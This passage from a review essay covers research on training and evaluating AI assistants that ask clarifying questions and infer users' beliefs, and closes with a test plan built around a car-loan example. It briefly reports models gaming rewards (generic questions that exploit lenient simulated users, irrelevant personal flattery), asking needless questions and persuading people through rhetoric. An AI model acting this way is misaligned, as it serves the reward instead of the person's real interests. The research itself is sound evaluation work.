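4. They train the original model on the questions in the conversations they kept, and on answers written after those conversations. They then repeat the process with the improved model.

If the person were B, the ideal answer would say that the instalment stays the same and suggest asking for a longer term. A question that led the person to mention the pay cut would make this answer more probable, so the method would keep that question.

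After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in 72% of cases. When the original model wrote both answers, one after its own questions and one after the trained model's, GPT-4 preferred the second in at most 57% of cases. Better questions therefore explain only part of the gain, and much of it came from learning to use what the person had said. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly argues that answering well after a clarification is the main difficulty in question answering.

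The method also rewards personal details whether or not they matter. One ideal answer told an astrophysicist who likes sailing to find a relaxing routine before an interview, "just as sailing calms you". A question about hobbies would make that sentence more probable without making the advice much better.

Zhang, Knox and Choi score clarifying questions and direct answers on the same scale. They start with short factual questions that different people had answered differently, and treat each answer as the one a particular user wanted. For example, a question about "football" may come from a fan of either of two sports. For each possible clarifying question, a model simulates every user's reply, and the assistant then answers each user's original question. The clarifying question's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted. The researchers score a direct answer the same way,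 and prefer it in a tie to discourage needless questions.

This let the researchers test the suspected cause. They trained models to ask questions, then improved the questions using either the outcome for each simulated user or an existing reward model that had learned from comparisons of single replies. The table shows how well the final answers matched what users wanted, scored out of 100.

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
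|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Ask, without further training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Ask, trained on single-reply scores | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Ask, trained on outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Outcomes were the better guide for all three models. The advantage of asking over answering directly is less certain, because asking helped even when a question had only one correct answer and needed no clarification. Unlike most people who ask factual questions, the simulated users knew the answer they were supposed to want. The researchers removed replies that stated it outright, but the remaining replies may have contained hints.

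### Rewarding the whole conversation

A single exchange is too short for tasks such as writing a document, where people work out what they want as they go. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, therefore score a reply by simulating the next few exchanges and rating the whole conversation:

reward = success at the task + engagement − length penalty

GPT-4o-mini plays a user whose goal is hidden from the assistant. Another model rates how engaging the conversation is, from 0 to 1. The reward includes this rating, minus a penalty that grows with the amount of text, up to 1. The assistant learns to prefer replies that earn a high average reward over several simulated continuations of the conversation.

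In one example, the user wants a program that splits a text file into words. One reply guesses the details and gets them wrong, and the other asks about them. A model judging helpfulness rated the guess higher. Both replies scored zero for task success, because the first gave a wrong solution and the second gave none. The question scored clearly higher only when the score included later exchanges. In a wider test on document writing, training on scores that included later exchanges also produced better assistants than training on scores for the immediate reply.

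With simulated users, the version of CollabLLM that continued learning during training solved 13.0% of coding problems, compared with 9.3% for the original model and 11.0% for the original model instructed to ask questions. On maths problems, the figures were 16.5%, 11.0% and 12.5%. CollabLLM also scored much higher for interactivity, but this is less impressive because the reward included engagement.

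The researchers then asked 201 people to write a blog post, story or personal statement with one of the three assistants. CollabLLM's users were 17.6% more satisfied than users of the original model and finished 10.4% sooner. They also finished 15.6% sooner than people whose assistant only had instructions to ask. One participant said that assistant "asked me the same questions over and over". Some of CollabLLM's users complained, more mildly, that it asked for information they had already given.

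This is better evidence than a simulation, but the participants rated their own documents, and everyone had to exchange at least eight messages, which favours a talkative assistant. The research on sycophancy also shows that people can be satisfied with poor advice.

### Asking before a long task

Asking first is especially useful when an assistant is about to spend half an hour on a research report, because the user may not notice a misunderstanding until the report is done. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to question the user before a separate research agent starts work.

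The researchers begin with 50 detailed research tasks and remove some of the stated requirements, which the model must then recover. They take further requirements, such as an angle the reader would expect, from the criteria for grading the reports. They arrange questions about all these requirements in a graph that shows which questions make sense only after others, then follow different routes through it to produce 2,347 exchanges.

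Training has two parts. In the first, the model learns from the prepared conversations. In the second, the researchers add conversations between the model and a simulated user, who may object that a question is repetitive or irrelevant. The reward for an acceptable question is:

reward = 2 × similarity to a requirement worth asking about next + format score

The format score is 1 for one question, 0.5 for two at once, and 0 for more. A single question with a similarity of 0.7 earns 2.4 in total. If the model repeats a question, a penalty replaces the similarity score, so the first repeat earns −3 and the second −7.

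IntentRL scored 36% and 27% on two measures of how well its questions matched the hidden requirements, compared with 11% and 7% for the questions built into OpenAI's research agent. Reports from that agent scored 36.6 with no questions, 40.3 with OpenAI's questions and 44.9 with IntentRL's.

These results probably overstate how well the method works, since the training and test requirements came partly from the same benchmark's grading criteria. On a different benchmark with realistic user profiles, IntentRL's questions raised the score for how well OpenAI's reports suited the user from 5.3 to 6.1. CollabLLM's questions led to almost the same score.

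Without the simulated conversations, the model did just as well on the prepared conversations, but its main score with simulated users fell from 36% to 23%. A model trained only to imitate the prepared conversations matched them more closely but was worse at live questioning, perhaps because it had memorised particular sequences of questions.

### Learning to ask too much

Rewarding a model for good questions can lead it to ask unnecessary ones. Andukuri and colleagues found that when they trained their model only on questions, it lost the ability to answer. When they trained it on GPT-4's ideal answers, its answers included made-up facts about the person, because GPT-4's contained details that nobody had mentioned in the conversation. Training the model on its own answers avoided both problems.

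On a test it had not been trained for, CollabLLM still asked more often than the original model, but it was not much better at choosing when to ask. It asked for clarification on about 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, and on about 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. If 10 requests in 100 were ambiguous, CollabLLM would ask about 5 of those and about 25 of the clear ones, so five out of six of its questions would be needless. The original model would have a similar proportion of needless questions but would ask only about 10 in total.

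Zhang, Knox and Choi had the same difficulty. When their Llama 2 model could choose between asking and answering, it asked 56% of the time and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 for asking equally often but at random. IntentRL avoids this choice by always asking a fixed number of questions. The researchers chose nine because results improved up to that point and were worse at twelve. Nine questions may be reasonable before a long report, but A would not put up with them before learning how to make a repayment.

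Rewarding an assistant for questions that look good can make it less useful on unfamiliar tasks. Deng and colleagues compared their training method, which rewards a small model for information gain, with rewarding the model for questions that another model judged to be good. Both versions trained only on customer service for shops, where each raised an agent's success rate from 16.5% to 18.3%. On airline tasks, which neither had trained on, the information-gain version raised the rate from 14.3% to 17.3%, while the version trained on judged quality lowered it to 8.0%.

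### From simulated users to real people

A model can also learn to exploit the habits of whoever plays the user. Deng and colleagues found that if a simulated user reveals its goal in response to any question, the model can earn the reward by asking something generic. They therefore used a strict simulated user that reveals information only when a question is specific and relevant. However, training with strict users may discourage open questions such as "What made you think about repaying it now?", which work because people volunteer things the advisor had not thought to ask about.

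Even changing the model that simulates the user can weaken the results. STaR-GATE's success rate fell from 72% to 65% or 62% at best when other models played the user.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how well training with simulated users carries over to real ones. They trained copies of a small assistant that differed only in the simulated user. One copy practised with a language model instructed to act like a user, and another with a model trained on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

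In a study of 283 people, participants preferred the first copy to the untrained assistant 51% of the time, no better than chance, even though its scores had risen during training. They preferred the second copy 58% of the time. Using a larger model to act as the user did not help the first approach, but using a larger model trained on real messages did help the second. Suh and colleagues trained their assistants for general conversation, so the results might differ for assistants trained specifically to ask questions. The study is still a reason to doubt gains measured only with simulated users, as in STaR-GATE and IntentRL.

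The best evidence so far that training an assistant to ask questions can carry over to real people comes from image generation. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) start with a very detailed description of a picture, hide some of the details and rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant questions a simulated user who knows the full description, then writes its own. Its reward is the share of hidden details it recovers, so if the request leaves out three equally important details and the assistant's description includes two, the reward is two-thirds. Some simulated users stop answering after a while, and the assistant doesn't know when this will happen, so it has a reason to ask the most useful questions first.

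The researchers then ran a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions. Participants wrote their own requests and decided when to stop. They matched a reference picture more closely with the trained assistant than with the untrained one, while answering fewer questions and spending less time.

However, each participant had a target picture and could see whether the result matched it. C may not have decided when to buy a home, and B could answer every question honestly without mentioning that the instalment is supposed to fall. STaR-GATE, CollabLLM, IntentRL and the image study all reward the assistant for meeting a goal or recovering details that the simulated user already knows. To train an assistant for B, researchers would need simulated users who hold false beliefs, and a reward for discovering and correcting those beliefs.

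## Testing whether an assistant has understood the person

An assistant can work out what a person wants and still give bad advice, and a person can get good advice and still decide badly. An assistant might infer that B expects a lower instalment but explain the repayment anyway. Or it might mention that the instalment will stay at €365 in a ninth paragraph that B never reads. A test can therefore measure:

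- whether the assistant infers the person's goal and beliefs;
- whether it uses what it has inferred;
- whether the person ends up better off.

Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the next.

### Knowing what someone believes without using it

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests separately whether a model can infer what a person knows and whether it can use that inference. It contains 1,147 two-sentence stories in which somebody lacks a piece of information. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. The model must say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and whether it would be reasonable for her to pay. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

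| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Scores far below 50% are worse than guessing. The models seem to have judged Mary by what the reader knows instead of what she knows. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that a neighbour who sees the toolbox would alert animal control, and it made the same mistake when told to think step by step.

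Reminding a model of its own answer to the first question helped more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on what the person would do, and from 24.9% to 84.1% on whether it was reasonable. GPT-4o's score on the last question still reached only 42.2%.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found a similar effect in small models. A reminder raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on what people would do from 28.9% to 63.2%. Showing it a related question with the answer raised that score almost as much, but lowered its score on whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. The exact figures depend on how researchers run the test, since Gu and colleagues measured the same model's two scores without help at 38.5% and 54.6%.

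Newer models vary widely. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on real counselling and persuasion conversations. Most identified what a speaker wanted or believed at least 80% of the time. But when given only a description of the speaker's state of mind and asked to choose how the conversation continued, most scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing, though Gemini 3 Pro scored about 83%. Models did better as the researchers gave them more of the conversation, which an advisor would normally have.

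Some models are better at acting on beliefs than at answering questions about them. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan and act to give someone else a particular belief. GPT-5 did better than people, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as people. The researchers also gave the models a question-and-answer version of each of 440 false-belief cases. GPT-5 acted successfully in 82% of the cases it had answered correctly and 73% of those it had not, so its answers did little to predict whether it could act successfully.

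*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) put several AI agents in a simulated house where each had private information and could send only a few messages. On a hard set of tasks, none of seven leading models completed any task in all three attempts, although they correctly answered an average of 45% of questions about what their partners knew. The researchers generated the hard set mostly from examples of tasks that earlier models had failed. On the standard set, Gemini Pro completed 39% of tasks but answered only 28% of the questions correctly.

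A test of whether an assistant would help B therefore has to examine the assistant's advice, not only what it says B believes.

### Finding out what someone believes

These tests supply the evidence about the person, which an advisor usually has to gather. In MindGames, a persuasion game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a certain policy proposal. The persuader knows what all three proposals would do, and the target knows only part of it. Revealing nothing fails, and so does revealing everything, because the target would then prefer a different proposal. The persuader has to learn what the target knows and values, then reveal the right facts.

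*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) reports the first version of the test. People did better than OpenAI's o1-preview when they had to discover the target's views, and worse when they could see those views. The follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), repeated the test with the later model o3. The target was a program that answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information.

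| Persuader | Success when the target's views were visible | Success when they were hidden |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 65% | 6% |
| People | 22% | 29% |

The researchers estimated the rate of success by chance at about 10%. With the views hidden, o3 asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 per game against 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5). An advisor who behaved like this would explain everything about early repayment before finding out why the person was interested. Comparing results with hidden and visible views is useful for testing advice too, because it shows whether an assistant fails because it lacks information or despite having it.

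When people played the target, o3 succeeded in 51% of games with hidden views, compared with 34% for human persuaders. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 won people over with rhetoric, which had no effect on the program. If so, a person's agreement with advice is weak evidence that the advisor understood them.

### Requests that rest on a false belief

*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to B's case. It tests whether a model can help someone whose request follows from a mistake. For example, a programmer sees an error message about a missing package and asks the assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment, so reinstalling the package as asked would not fix the error.

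The researchers made each false belief possible to infer in four steps:

1. They took a task from an existing collection, which fixed the true situation and the right solution.
2. A language model wrote what the user could see, what they wrongly believed, and the request that followed from it.
3. The model then wrote ten turns of conversation in which the user acted on that belief.
4. GPT-5.2 scored the case from 0 to 5 on several criteria, including whether the user's behaviour pointed to this belief and not another. The researchers rewrote cases that scored below 4, and dropped those that still failed after five rewrites.

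This left 390 cases about software, teaching, cultural knowledge and personal preferences. For each, a model turned the correct answer into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply corrects the user's mistake. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, marked the replies. It agreed with human markers 83–87% of the time, though it was also one of the six models under test.

The table shows the average share of checklist items that five of the models met, giving the four subjects equal weight.

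| Model | Identifies the belief | Solves the problem | Solves it when told to infer the belief first | Same, with ten turns of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 24% | 37% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 33% | 38% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 42% | 48% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 45% | 20% | 31% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 26% | 5% | 11% | 28% |

Telling GPT-5.6 Sol to infer the user's belief and background first raised its score for solutions by 13 points, compared with less than 2 for telling it to think step by step. Models generally found better solutions when the researchers supplied the user's true belief and background, and worse ones when they supplied another user's.

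The conversation history helped most, which is encouraging for advisors who ask questions. But the researchers gave the history only to models they had also told to infer the belief, so we can't tell how much the history would have helped alone.

Ruan and colleagues call one type of failure "premise-blind repair". In their example, a home cook tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water, believing that it works like a stock concentrate. The model InternLM suggested adding egg yolk or cornflour to bind the mixture, while GPT-5 explained that the paste should not go in the pot. An assistant that helped B fill in the repayment form would make the same mistake as InternLM.

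The researchers also had software experts read 100 long sessions between real programmers and coding agents. In 47 of them, the first instruction was incomplete, wrong or both. The agent followed the instruction literally in 22 of those sessions, and noticed and dealt with the problem in only 9. In the other 16, it asked a question but accepted the user's mistaken view of the problem. An assistant would make the same mistake with B by asking, "Which account should the €6,000 come from?" The number of questions an assistant asks is therefore a poor measure of whether it has understood the person.

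BASIS gives the model a conversation that is already written, so it does not test whether the model can ask the right question. But it offers part of what training for someone like B would need. Ruan and colleagues rewarded a small model for identifying and handling false beliefs, and the model's solution scores rose in all four subjects.

### Judging advice with the person in view

An accurate reply can still be wrong for the person who reads it. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to common questions about health and money. Professionals in those fields invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, describing each by 14 facts such as income and debts. Another model, o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for an unspecified user and then for each client.

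The answers averaged about 5 ("safe") for an unspecified user, but the same answers averaged about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients. Financial answers scored slightly higher for clients with low vulnerability than for the unspecified user. Instructions for repaying the car loan would probably show the same pattern for A and B.

The assistants had not seen the clients' details, so the low scores reflect the harm of missing information rather than poor reasoning. The researchers then added up to five facts about the client to the question. The average score for highly vulnerable clients rose to almost 4, still about a point below the rating for an unspecified user. Scores were similar whether the facts were those that professionals considered most relevant or those that people said they would mention, because the two lists were nearly the same.

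That overlap may make people look more forthcoming than they are. The participants ranked facts on a list, but someone writing to an assistant has to think of the facts unaided. The researchers also did not check o3's ratings against experts' ratings, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 450 questions about online privacy, safety and security, rewritten from questions on Reddit. Human experts wrote a scoring guide for each question. Eighteen models answered every question five times and scored 82% on average, but 14% of the replies scored below 65%, which the researchers consider potentially problematic. The share of these low-scoring replies ranged from 7% for GPT-5 to 36% for Qwen 3.

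Some low-scoring answers were dangerous. Most models explained how to remove spyware but did not warn that suddenly removing it could provoke a violent partner. One suggested visiting a shop in disguise because "abusers rarely go to stores midday". Other replies missed a probable false belief. When someone asked about copying a file into an encrypted vault and deleting it securely, models praised the vault without explaining that the original file would still be there.

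HelpBench includes only questions that a model could answer in one reply, so it does not reward asking for more information. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of health conversations, does reward this in its part on "context seeking". But it scores only the model's next message, so a model gets credit for a good question whether or not it would use the person's answer well.

An assistant that can search the web still needs to ask the person questions. In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested three models on real users' questions and found that web search did not consistently improve the answers. Common failures included handling vulnerable people poorly and assuming that the user was in the United States. In the car loan example, an assistant that made this assumption could give the wrong rules on early repayment.

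### Whether people end up better off

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) provides the most direct evidence about outcomes. The randomised trial involved 1,298 adults in the UK and ten invented medical situations, such as a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors agreed on the best action for each situation, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a patient should consider.

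Participants imagined themselves in one or two of these situations, chose an action and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly web search or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the models. The table compares how often the models named at least one relevant condition when given the descriptions and when talking to participants.

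| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of their final answers. The comparison group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. The models alone chose the right action in 56.3% of cases on average. People using them did so in less than 44.2% of cases, which was no better than the comparison group.

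So information was lost at two points, one of them before the model gave its opinion. The researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and situation, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out details the model needed. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Some participants also narrowed the conversation with questions such as "Could this be related to stress?"

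The larger loss came between the conversations and the participants' answers. Models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but participants included one in only about a third of their answers. Choosing a relevant condition was not easy, because the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation and only 34% of these were relevant. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

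Better questions would address only the first loss. To address the second, an assistant would have to check what the person had understood, for example by asking B, "What do you expect to pay next month?"

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are far out of date. A current model might ask more and contradict itself less. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical tests, but were unsure whether people using them would do better too. The participants were also acting from a written description. Real patients know their symptoms first-hand, but they may be frightened and have no written description to work from.

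### How well simulated users predict real ones

Many results in earlier sections come from simulated users, because they are cheap and available at any hour. Bean and colleagues checked how far simulated users can be trusted by repeating their trial with a language model playing the patient.

The simulated patients did much better than the real participants, choosing the right action in 57.3% of conversations and naming a relevant condition in 60.7%. They were also far too uniform, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and situation, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

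A simulation that is too optimistic could still be useful if it showed which situations are hardest. If it did this perfectly, a situation 10 points harder for simulated patients would also be 10 points harder for people. For choosing an action, such a situation was only about 2 to 3 points harder for people, depending on the model, and the estimates were very uncertain. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between difficulty for simulated patients and difficulty for people.

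Exam questions were no better as a guide. Models sometimes scored above 80% on standard medical exam questions about the same conditions, while the people using them scored below 20%.

One likely reason is that a simulated patient can see the whole description and repeats the details that matter, while a person has to guess which ones do. Bean and colleagues simply instructed a model to act as the patient. Suh and colleagues had more success in training with a simulator built from real people's messages, so better simulators may also predict better, but this would still need to be tested for the kind of advice in question. A simulator of B, for instance, would have to act on the false belief about the instalment without ever hinting that it might be false.

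### A test plan

The following plan tests inference, advice and outcomes together. It uses the car loan, but any decision with checkable facts would work.

1. **Write matched cases.** Describe several people who would send the same opening message for different reasons, like A, B and C. Ask loan advisers to agree on the best advice for each before the test begins. Include plenty of people like A, so that an assistant that questions everyone gets no free credit for it.
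2. **Recruit real people and plant the false belief.** Give each participant one of these situations. Participants who know that B's belief is false cannot hold it, so give them papers from an earlier loan on which a repayment lowered the instalment. Give the new contract only to the assistant. Tell participants about the deception afterwards.
3. **Assign participants at random** to the four groups below.

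| Group | What the participant receives |
|---|---|
| Immediate answer | One reply to the opening message, with no questions |
| Dialogue | A conversation in which the assistant can ask anything |
| Same advice, no dialogue | Only the final advice that someone in the dialogue group received for the same situation |
| Full information | One reply from an assistant that has read the participant's situation |

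4. **Measure each stage separately.**
   - For inference, stop a copy of the assistant just before it gives its advice and ask how likely it thinks each goal and belief is. Use a copy because the question could work as a reminder, as in SimpleToM, and change the advice.
   - For advice, have experts fill in a checklist, including whether the reply makes clear that the instalment stays at €365. They should know the participant's situation but not the group.
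   - For outcomes, score the participant's decision, for example from 10 for the best result to −10 for B spending the savings.
   - For corrected beliefs, ask participants before and after what they would pay in the month after a €6,000 repayment. Hide the first question among others so that it does not give the problem away. Count people who go from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right.
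   - For the cost of questions, record their number, the time they take, how tiring people find them and how many people give up.

Satisfaction should not count as success, since people tend to prefer sycophantic advice.

Suppose people's decisions score an average of 4.0 after an immediate answer, 7.2 after a dialogue, 6.5 after the dialogue's advice is given without the dialogue, and 8.0 after a single reply based on full information. Full information improves a single reply by 4.0 points, and the assistant's questions recover 2.5 of them. Taking part in the conversation adds another 0.7, perhaps because people understand the advice better. If the assistant asks an average of 1.5 questions per person, and 1 point is subtracted per question for the time and patience it takes, dialogue still scores 1.7 points higher than an immediate answer.

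Results for people like B should be reported separately, because a good average could come entirely from people like A. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in corrected beliefs from 50% to 70%, each group needs about 90 people like B. If only one participant in five were like B, each group would need about 450 people in total. Recruiting extra people like B is cheaper, as long as the average is then weighted to match how common they are in the population.

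Testers can run the plan with simulated users first, to expose cases that are confusing or too easy. Testers can then compare the simulated users' results with real people's, case by case. If the same cases are hard in both sets of results, simulated users can screen later versions of the assistant between trials with people.
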